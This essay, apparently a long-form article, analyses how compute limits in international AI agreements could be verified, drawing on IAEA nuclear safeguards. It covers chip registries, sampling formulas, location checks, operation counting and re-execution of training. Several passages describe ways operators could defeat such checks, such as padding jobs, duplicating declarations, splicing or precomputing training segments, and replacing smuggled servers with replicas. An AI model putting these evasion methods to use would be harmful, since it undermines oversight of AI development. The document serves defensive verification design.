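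Suppose a plant makes 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, starting from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaving tails at 0.3%. It needs 1,144 tonnes of feed and produces 1,044 tonnes of tails, and the formula gives about 720,000 SWU. Inspectors can weigh and sample the cylinders of product and tails after the centrifuges have stopped, as long as the cylinders are still on site. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, from Los Alamos and the IAEA, put the uncertainty of laboratory enrichment measurements at about 0.1 to 0.5%.

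Knowing the plant's capacity would be of little use without uranium to measure. It takes about 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. If the example plant's capacity is 720,000 SWU a year, it can do that in two and a half days. An inspector who knew only the capacity, and relied on the operator to say which days the plant was idle, would be in as weak a position as the verifier at the data centre.

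If the operator of a centrifuge plant brings in uranium that isn't in its records, enriches it, and removes both the product and the tails, the accounts for the declared cylinders still balance. Boyer and colleagues wrote that the IAEA's methods at centrifuge plants needed improvement to detect undeclared production with adequate probability. Inspectors can respond in ways such as visiting the centrifuge halls unannounced, and the undeclared uranium must still have come from somewhere and gone somewhere.

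A data centre is always in this position. An operator can bring in the data for a forbidden run and take out the finished model without changing any stock that the inspectors measure.

Reactor power, which the operator uses to calculate plutonium production, is another rate. The IAEA can monitor it directly, using neutron detectors outside the shielding or, mainly at research reactors, by measuring the temperature and flow of the coolant. It can also check afterwards, because running a reactor, even secretly for a month, changes the fuel in the core. Inspectors can measure the gamma radiation from spent fuel and compare it with what a model predicts from the declared operating history.

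The operator might have removed that fuel years ago. Some reactors, including the one at Yongbyon that produces North Korea's plutonium, have graphite cores to slow the neutrons. The graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium, and passing neutrons change the ratios of their isotopes. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004), a primer from an American national laboratory, explains how to estimate a reactor's total plutonium production from these changes.

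The principle is simple for a single isotope. Fluence, Φ, is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, added up over the reactor's life. The cross-section, s, measures how readily the isotope absorbs them. The fraction of the isotope that remains is

remaining fraction = e^(−sΦ)

Titanium-48 has a cross-section of about 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ cm². After a fluence of 10²² neutrons per square centimetre, 7.6% of it has become titanium-49. This roughly doubles the share of titanium-49, which is about 5% in natural titanium, and a laboratory can easily detect the change. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons several hundred times as readily and would be gone long before then, so it is better suited to reactors that have run only briefly.

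The formula depends on the total fluence, not on when the reactor ran. The method therefore doesn't require a detailed operating history, as the primer says, although having one reduces the uncertainty. Converting the isotope ratios into kilograms of plutonium requires a computer model of the reactor, as *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced* (2006) describes.

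According to *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, analysts used the method to estimate the plutonium from a reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales without knowing how much the operator, Nuclear Electric, had declared. A second estimate should be done this way so that the operator's number can't influence it.

The estimate can still be too imprecise to settle a dispute. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, find that gaps in the operating history and uncertain nuclear data can affect the result significantly, potentially making it hard to match with a state's declaration. Since the method estimates a lifetime total, even a small percentage error can be a lot of plutonium. For a reactor that has produced 500 kg, a 2% error is 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

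### What a computation leaves behind

Reactor graphite works as a record of plutonium production because the neutrons that change its titanium impurities come from the same chain reaction that makes the plutonium, and because the graphite blocks stay in the core. A data centre might have a similar record, since training produces a model, chips give off heat, and hardware wears out.

IAEA inspectors already look for traces of nuclear material by wiping surfaces with clean cotton and sending the cloths to laboratories, which can identify individual particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and sees "no obvious analogues for AI".

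The most promising candidate for a lasting trace of computation is the trained model itself, which consists of parameters, also called weights. The weights persist, but they take up little space. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would hold 14 copies at about $6 each. The chip-hours for a forbidden run at the example site would cost about $139 million. Someone could carry the model out of the building in a pocket, and the operator can delete any copies that remain.

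Even if inspectors find a model's file, they can't use it to account for the compute that trained the model. The file is the same size after a day of training as after three months, and five copies don't imply five training runs. The number of operations depends on the parameters and on how many tokens the model processed during training, but the file normally contains only the parameters. An undeclared model would still be serious evidence, like a particle of highly enriched uranium on a cotton cloth. It suggests that somebody did something forbidden, but doesn't show how much work it took or where they did it. Finding no undeclared model is very weak evidence of innocence.

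Heat has the opposite problem, since it is plentiful but doesn't stay. Cooling systems have to remove it about as fast as the chips produce it, or the chips overheat, so no stock of heat builds up for inspectors to measure later. Baker describes how analysts can pick out a warm building in infrared satellite images, or look for a roof where snow doesn't settle. Such an image shows that the building was warm around the time it was taken. Baker and colleagues give heat a modest role in data centres, as a sanity check on electricity readings.

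If inspectors know the mix of isotopes in a container of plutonium, they can calculate the quantity from the heat it gives off. Plutonium produces heat through radioactive decay for as long as it exists, whether or not anyone uses it. A chip that ran throughout September and then sat idle gives off no extra heat in October, so measuring its heat then would not reveal its earlier use.

Wear is the closest thing to the graphite record, because it stays in the chip and builds up. Transistors slow slightly as they age, and on-chip sensors nicknamed silicon odometers measure the slowdown by comparing a circuit in regular use with a protected reference circuit. Baker and colleagues mention wear only as one of several factors that affect how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy.

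Wear is a poor count of a chip's operations. It depends on voltage and temperature as well as time, and the operator has some control over all three. Part of the slowdown that wear causes can reverse while the chip rests. Wear also tends to build up more slowly as a chip gets older. If the slowdown grew with the fifth root of time in use, for example, a secret 25th month of work would increase it by only 0.8%, and a sensor would have to detect that increase despite everything else that affects the reading.

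A sufficiently precise odometer could help with the site whose operator claims the chips were idle for a week, because it might show that they had been busy. It would help far less with the two identical halls, because serving customers also stresses transistors. At the same voltage and temperature, a chip may age as much from answering questions as from training a forbidden model.

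## Counting chips

An inspector can learn little from a chip's wear about what it has computed, but can confirm that the chip is in its rack. A verifier might keep accounts of four quantities: chips, operations, peak capacity over time and energy. Of these, chips are the most like the sealed fuel assemblies of an item facility because, unlike nuclear material handled in bulk, they don't evaporate or stick to the inside of pipes.

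### The chip balance

For one site and one period, the account is

chip balance = opening count + deliveries − transfers − retirements − closing count

Transfers are working chips that leave for another site, and retirements are chips that the operator has scrapped. Suppose the example site starts the quarter with 100,000 accelerators, receives 4,000, sends 2,500 elsewhere and scraps 110 that have failed. It should end with 101,390. If inspectors count only 101,070, then 320 chips are missing, or 0.3% of the stock. A gap of that size wouldn't concern inspectors at a plant making plutonium fuel, where the IAEA expects measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5%. But chips are counted, not weighed, so inspectors can't attribute the missing 320 to imprecise measurement.

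The balance should be zero because a chip remains one whole object from the factory to the scrapyard, and the equation lists every way it can enter or leave the site's stock. Two people who count carefully will also get the same number, which is not true of two laboratories assaying plutonium.

Recording serial numbers makes the account stronger than a bare count. If an operator removes 320 new accelerators and fills the empty slots with old ones, the total still matches but the serial numbers don't. Inspectors can also use the serial numbers to work out which chips are missing and who last had them.

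### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could check a site's chip deliveries against the manufacturer's shipping records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes doing this for specialised AI chips worldwide. Monitors would start by counting what the fabrication plants produce. The plants send wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, to other companies for cutting and packaging. If any went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, its number would go into a directory under that owner's name, and someone would have to update the entry whenever the chip changed owner or broke.

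The scheme is plausible mainly because so few companies are involved. Shavit writes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer in 2023. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover most of the stock by dealing with these five companies, although a secret stockpile would more likely be in the other 29%.

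A verifier can also estimate the number of chips from their components. AI chips contain stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are made mostly by two or three companies. If a design needs six stacks, a factory that received six million of them can't have made more than a million chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much memory, packaging and silicon each chip designer uses. The estimates are meant to find bottlenecks in the supply chain, but a verifier could do the same arithmetic to look for undeclared production.

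A manufacturer could still cheat at the start of the chain. Some of the chips on a wafer are usually defective, so if nobody examines the rejects, a factory could write off working chips as scrap. Unmeasured waste at a plutonium plant creates the same opportunity to cheat.

### Sources of error

Operators replace chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 chips a year. If its operator also took 320 working chips and reported them as dead, the apparent failure rate would rise to 0.77%, which inspectors might attribute to a bad batch. The remedy is to require the operator to hand over dead chips, and to accept a chip as retired only after an inspector has seen what is left of it. Shavit suggests an investigation in the rare case that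 an owner reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

Replacement chips come from a store of spares, which inspectors have to count along with the running machines. Chips in transit are harder to reach. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026. If each took four weeks to get from Broadcom to a rack, about 250,000 would be in transit at any time. An inspector who compared the factory's total with the data centres' totals on one day would find that many missing. A directory can account for these chips by naming a holder for each one, provided that inspectors may also visit warehouses.

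A registry may also miss chips that companies sold before it opened. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might not be able to locate them. *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued after a registry opened, the older chips would make up 16% of all the capacity ever sold after two years, and about 6% after three. Their share would fall only because the total grew. Each old chip would still do as much work as before, so a forbidden run of a fixed size would remain just as feasible on unregistered chips until they wore out. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years.

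False identities are a more serious problem because they make the count wrong. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the conspirators shipped out the real servers and replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read labels would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment actually works. A stronger check is to power up the chip and have it answer a challenge with a cryptographic key the manufacturer built into it.

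### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to test all 100,000 chips. They can draw a random sample from the register and use the IAEA's rule for containers, with N chips on the register, d false entries and an accepted chance m of missing them all:

n = N × (1 − m^(1/d))

An entry is false if the chip has gone or a replica has taken its place.

The value of d depends on the size of the run that inspectors want to prevent. At 40% utilisation, each chip at the example site does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ about 320. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, m is 0.05. With d = 320, m^(1/d) is 0.99068, and n is 100,000 × 0.00932, or 932.

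| Size of the hidden run | Chips missing from the site | Checks needed among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 932 |

Ten checks are enough in the first case because almost a third of the site's chips are missing. The rule slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it approximates an exact probability calculation. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the approximation led to larger samples than necessary at a fuel plant. For the example site, the exact calculation gives 8 and 931 checks.

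The formula's assumptions matter more than the rounding. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that it treats all items as equal in weight, which they seldom are. Chips, for instance, differ in speed. If the operator takes only chips that are twice as fast as the rest, it needs 160 instead of 320, and inspectors have to check 1,855 instead of 932. They would do better to sample each chip model separately. If inspectors spot only half of the replicas they examine, the 932 checks become 1,864.

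An operator can also spread the loss across sites. Suppose it takes 32 chips from each of ten sites that hold 100,000 chips each. An inspector who makes 932 checks at one site has a 26% chance of detecting any loss. Making 932 checks at each of the ten sites brings the chance back to 95%. Shavit worries about several owners pooling small shares of their chips this way, perhaps on a government's orders, and suggests sampling the world's entire stock of chips as if it had a single owner.

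Shavit estimates that inspectors would need roughly 232,000 checks a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, among ten million chips anywhere on Earth. At 1,000 checks per inspector each year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The inspectors would also read activity logs from the chips, which is more demanding than checking a serial number. There may now be more than ten million chips, and the work grows in proportion to their number.

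A sample from the register can reveal absent chips but not unregistered ones. To find those, inspectors have to draw another sample from the racks and look up each chip's number in the register. Neither sample will reveal a building that the inspectors don't know about. In his history of nuclear verification, Baker notes that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

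### Estimates of the world's chips

Without a public register, outsiders have to estimate how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this mainly from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, it splits revenue by chip model and divides by estimated prices. It converts counts of different chips to H100-equivalents using their peak rates in 8-bit formats. Most of the 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Later estimates are near 20 million.

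These figures count delivered chips. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and a chip may wait some time after delivery before it goes into service.

Smuggling is harder to estimate because the people involved hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of the chips that reached China in breach of American export controls up to the end of 2025. On the export side, it adds up the chips alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total for errors, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. The result is 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After an adjustment for buyers who bypass the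 sellers, this gives 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulations to get its headline figure of 660,000.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate into 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds legal imports, domestic production and capacity that Chinese users rent abroad.

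| Quantity | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Public evidence and a probability model |
| Smuggled through 2025 (Zakaria) | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS estimate, projected forward |
| Smuggled through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged cases and grey-market sales |
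| Available to China, including rented capacity (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the sources of supply |

The smuggling estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's. The export-side estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also averages the two halves of its evidence as if they were independent, which narrows the interval, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the table shows.

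With ranges this wide, a worldwide balance could miss a run of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 would do about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so such a run would need about 16,000 of them, or 0.08% of a world total of 20 million. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership figures that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is more than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China, and enough for about 60 such runs at once.

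A worse defect of a balance made from the public estimates is that it would tend to close whether or not chips were missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* builds on the sales estimates, and its "Other" category contains what remains after subtracting the chips of known owners. The mistake in April arose because Epoch AI hadn't subtracted Oracle's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* works in the opposite direction for Amazon's Trainium chips, starting from an estimated 1.3 million chips at two data centres and assuming that these are perhaps half of all those deployed. These are sensible ways to map an industry, but they amount to by-difference accounting. A real balance would need the manufacturers' lists of serial numbers and a separate count at the sites.

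Narrower comparisons have been more revealing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves a gap of about 50,000, or 37%. The missing chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. With a register of chips, an inspector could identify which ones were missing and ask about them.

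Customs records allow a comparison similar to the shipper/receiver difference in nuclear accounting. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, because two customs services can classify or route the same goods differently. Tracing individual shipments produces firmer evidence but much less of it. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. It considers this almost certainly an understatement.

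### Registries and location checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, already has part of a chip account. Its licence applications and export filings show cumulative deliveries, but not the closing count, which is what a site has today. Chips are also harder to trace after the first sale, because Nvidia sells many of them through distributors, who sell to many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail.

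They propose that BIS set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. An essay in the magazine Asterisk makes a similar proposal and points to existing registers of cars, shares and nuclear material. It describes manufacturers' serial numbers as relatively hard to remove, though the Super Micro defendants allegedly got around this by using copies.

With a registry, BIS could pick chips at random and order their owners to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it difficult to fetch a chip from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make. This is true of a search that needs ten chips, but a search for 320 false entries would call in 932 chips from the example site, twice as many as the site replaces in a year. Inspectors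 would probably have to visit the site for that search.

A cheaper method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message from a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with its built-in key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 to $12.5 million a year. Someone has already built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

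Location checks could cover every connected chip instead of a sample, but they can't cover spares, chips in transit or machines that are switched off. An operator can also delay replies to make a chip's position less certain, or use an unusually direct line to make the chip seem closer than it is. The second trick fails if the verifier bases its distance limit on the speed of light instead of ordinary network speeds. A spy who controls a landmark server can falsify the measurement. Operators that isolate their machines from the internet for security would have to make an exception for these checks.

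American law so far requires little of this. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't include inventory logs, although data centres with a special authorisation, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, the latest step Avellar and Grunewald record in their September 2026 paper. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has also yet to create the central registry and a system of accredited auditors. CNAS found that the agency's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar and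 Grunewald doubt that this would close the funding gap.

Even a complete export registry would be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals. *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where export rules don't apply, and an American registry would not include the chips China makes for itself. Each side would have to allow chips to be counted in its own factories and data centres.

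### What a perfect count leaves open

If inspectors accounted for every chip, they would know the most computation a site could have done but not what it did, as with the two identical halls. The count often wouldn't show who used the chips either. *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not usage, and notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

This affects how much effort to spend on a precise count. Finding 320 missing chips takes about 930 checks and prevents roughly 10²⁴ operations a quarter. But an honest operator running the same site at 40% utilisation leaves about 470 times as much peak capacity unused on chips that are all present and correctly registered.

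## Operations performed

A verifier can't determine from a full count of chips how many operations went into a training run, which is what most compute rules limit. A limit on operations has the advantage of applying however the operator trains. A run of 10²⁶ operations breaks the limit whether it takes 32,000 of the example site's chips one quarter or 8,000 of them a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out that an agreement could also set its threshold as a speed, in FLOP/s. Inspectors could check a speed limit by counting and testing chips, but such a limit wouldn't stop a patient operator from training slowly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, concede that no metric is perfect but consider a FLOP threshold relatively straightforward to set.

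Operations are also the hardest of the four quantities to balance. Because they leave no stock, a verifier can only compare the number of operations the chips executed with the number the operator can show it spent on permitted work. No instrument outside the chips can measure the first number directly. Wasil and colleagues think an energy reading could be converted into a reasonable approximation, but perhaps one that reveals only large violations. The second number is easier to get because an honest operator wants to prove it.

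### Counting declared work

The operator can estimate the model operations in a language model's training run from the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens the model processed in training (D):

model operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for one parameter and one token:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations.
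2. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. For each layer of the model, it does two calculations that are each as large as the forward pass. One finds the changes to that layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. Together they take 4 operations.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

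By this rule, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion tokens. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which become significant in long texts. It is also easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses 25 billion per token, N should be 25 billion. An operator that entered 500 billion would get credit for twenty times as many operations as the model requires.

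Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the operations instead of calculating them, using either a profiler (software that logs what a program executes) or a hardware counter (a tally inside the chip). The operator could falsify the readings from both on its own machines, so the verifier would rerun a short part of the job on trusted hardware and scale up the readings from that run. These readings include repeated operations, which 6ND leaves out.

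A cloud provider often doesn't know what models its customers train, so it has to estimate the operations performed by multiplying the peak rate, utilisation, running time and number of accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit that starts from the provider's allocation logs and bills. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers the operations from power consumption. It then adds up each customer's jobs, compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year.

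Comparing reported jobs with billed hours can reveal a missing job but not a wrong utilisation figure. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation and estimates 10²⁴ operations, but the customer achieved 55%, the customer has performed 1.4 × 10²⁴. To catch customers that split their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

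### Repeated operations

The gap between model operations and hardware operations can be large. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which its chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier with a perfect count of the chips' operations would find a third of them missing from the declaration, even though the operator had done nothing wrong. A dishonest operator could declare the same run, repeat nothing, and use the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations for hidden work.

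A factor of 1.5 is a generous allowance for repeated operations. Most repeats are parts of the forward pass that the chip computes again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2ND operations to the 6ND model operations, for a total of 8ND, or 1.33 times the model operations.

At the example site, an honest operator does 3.1 × 10²⁶ model operations in a quarter. Even an allowance of 1.33 for repeated operations is too large there. If the verifier accepts that many repeats, an operator that repeats nothing has about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations to spare, just enough for a forbidden run. With an allowance of 1.5, it has 1.6 × 10²⁶ to spare.

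Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would forbid repeated operations altogether, which they expect would make training substantially less efficient. Inference is easier to account for because chips don't normally repeat operations when they run a finished model. Rerunning a training job can't show how much the operator repeated, because a repeated calculation gives the same result and leaves the trained model unchanged.

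### Running the work again

These rules give the size of a declared job but don't show that the operator ever ran it. The usual proposal for checking that is re-execution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would oblige operators to declare their chips' workloads and accept reruns of them. For a training run, the check has four steps:

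1. The operator saves snapshots of the model at intervals, and keeps the code, data, settings and random seeds.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone changes the record later.
3. After the run, the verifier picks pairs of consecutive snapshots at random.
4. In a data centre that both sides trust, the verifier starts from the first snapshot of each pair, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the second.

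For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of prompts and compares the answers.

Sampling works well against large frauds. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that rechecks a random share of training steps in a protected part of a processor. If 50 steps are entirely false, checking 10% of all steps has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 15% has a 99.97% chance.

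An operator that wants to free capacity for a forbidden run has to fake far more than 50 steps. At the example site, 10²⁶ operations are about a third of the declared work. If all the declared work is training, eight randomly chosen segments will include a false one at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 segments, rerunning eight would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 72 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips. With 100,000 segments, rerunning eight would take 17 hours, but the operator would have to save a hundred times as many snapshots.

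This arithmetic assumes that a false segment always fails the check. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and colleagues (2023), therefore set two conditions. The declared job must produce the claimed results, and it must be infeasible to produce such a record without doing the job. An operator could violate the second condition by computing parameter values in advance, hiding them in the data, and using training code that overwrites the model's parameters with them. The rerun would then reproduce the snapshots perfectly.

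An operator could also join segments from different runs. The record would then be false only at the joins, and if there is just one, a verifier that checks 10% of the segments has only a 10% chance of finding it. Tests that take little compute, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the parameters, are more useful because the verifier can run them on every segment.

The best defences require the operator to start from a random model that it didn't choose and to feed in the data in a random order. Random order defeats any attack that relies on a carefully arranged sequence of data. But it doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, because that data isn't available to shuffle in advance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks may emerge.

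### Why honest results differ

An honest operator can also fail a rerun if the verifier expects an exact match. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, explains that two runs from different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters, so there is no single correct model to compare with. But a few training steps from a known snapshot, with known data, are repeatable except for small rounding differences.

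Those differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit floating-point numbers, the largest of which is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, it rounds −65,503 back to −65,504, and the final sum is 0. Different chips add in different orders. In another example from the paper, Nvidia's A100 gives 0.0020 for a short multiplication, while its L40S gives 0 for the same one.

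The order can change on a single machine too, because it often depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the most likely token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition of inference and suggest a remedy for each:

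| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in the choice of tokens | Record the random seeds and use them again |
| Mixture-of-experts models whose answer to one prompt depends on others in the same batch | Rerun the whole batch |
| Rounding that depends on the order of addition | Use integers, or machines that keep a fixed order |
| Totals too large for the number format | Use an overflow rule that gives the same result in any order |
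| Different rounding rules in steps such as division | Agree on one rule |
| Hardware errors | Rerun calculations with large mismatches |

Integers solve the rounding problem because adding them is exact, but on an H100 they are no faster than the 8-bit floating-point numbers that some developers already use. Google DeepMind instead trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic machines. Hardware errors are a minor problem. At 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, the higher of two rates that Baker and colleagues cite, the example site would have six or seven in a quarter.

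### Tests of re-execution

Recent tests are designed either to eliminate the differences or to tolerate them. *Verde* (2025) eliminates them with a software library that makes different chips produce identical bits. The library adds an overhead of around 60% when training or running a Llama model with about a billion parameters on an A100. If the same overhead applied to everything at the example site, the operator would lose 37.5% of its output, worth $162 million a quarter at $2 per chip-hour. Results from a small model on one chip are a poor guide to a large cluster, but operators would resist losing even a fraction of that amount.

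*Verde* also has at least two servers run each job, which at least doubles the total computation. If the servers disagree, a referee narrows the dispute to one step and then to one operation within it. A verifier with its own trusted hardware can use random sampling instead, which takes much less computation.

Badash and colleagues imitate the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the operator's software. They reproduced large matrix multiplications from three Nvidia chip designs bit for bit, knowing only which chip had done the work. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic, but rerunning a whole job exactly also requires knowing the order of the other calculations. Ordinary processors are also far slower than accelerators, so the method is better suited to settling a dispute over a small calculation than to rerunning long segments.

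Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences. Their verifier uses the operator's random seed and measures how far each token in an answer is from the one it would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method can almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from one with its parameters compressed to 4 bits (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). This matters for compute accounting because a compressed model can require less chip time, and the operator could use the time saved for something else. The check adds no work for the operator. It also takes the verifier relatively little compute, because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, often at three to five times the speed of generating them.

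Tolerating differences between hardware makes a verifier less sensitive. With one Qwen model, outputs from honest runs on A100s and H200s differed enough that the verifier struggled to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider might exploit any tolerance for small discrepancies.

In training, the discrepancies accumulate, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) finds that the error in the rerun parameters grows with the length of the segment. Shorter segments are therefore easier to judge, but the operator has to compute hashes more often. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether a verifier can use sealed records of the model's errors and the size of each update to choose better segments than a random sample would. It covers fine-tuning (short additional training of an existing model) and requires the operator to disclose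 the model's intermediate states.

Operators would rather not disclose anything. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle let them prove a computation while keeping the model secret, but these proofs are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation for one system and a 13-billion-parameter model, in which a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

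### Duplicates and padding

If an operator runs a job once but declares it five times, it can present the same genuine snapshots for each declaration, and every rerun will succeed. Baker and colleagues propose searching the declarations for exact or near duplicates and allowing only a few, since a sensible operator would save a result and reuse it. It would also help if the verifier chose a new random starting point for each training run, because the operator couldn't then present old snapshots as a new run. Duplicates are harder to judge in inference, since thousands of customers may really ask the same question.

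An operator can also pad a job, for example by adding 30 billion useless parameters to a model with 40 billion useful ones, then skipping the useless ones when it runs the job. The 6ND rule would overstate the work done by a factor of 1.75, and a rerun would still give the right result. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to counter than duplication. They suggest using a compiler and an AI model to look for calculations that don't affect the output. The verifier could also check whether the model performs as well as others of its declared size, although such comparisons are imprecise. Useless operations that the chips actually execute don't help a cheat, because they can't also serve a hidden run.

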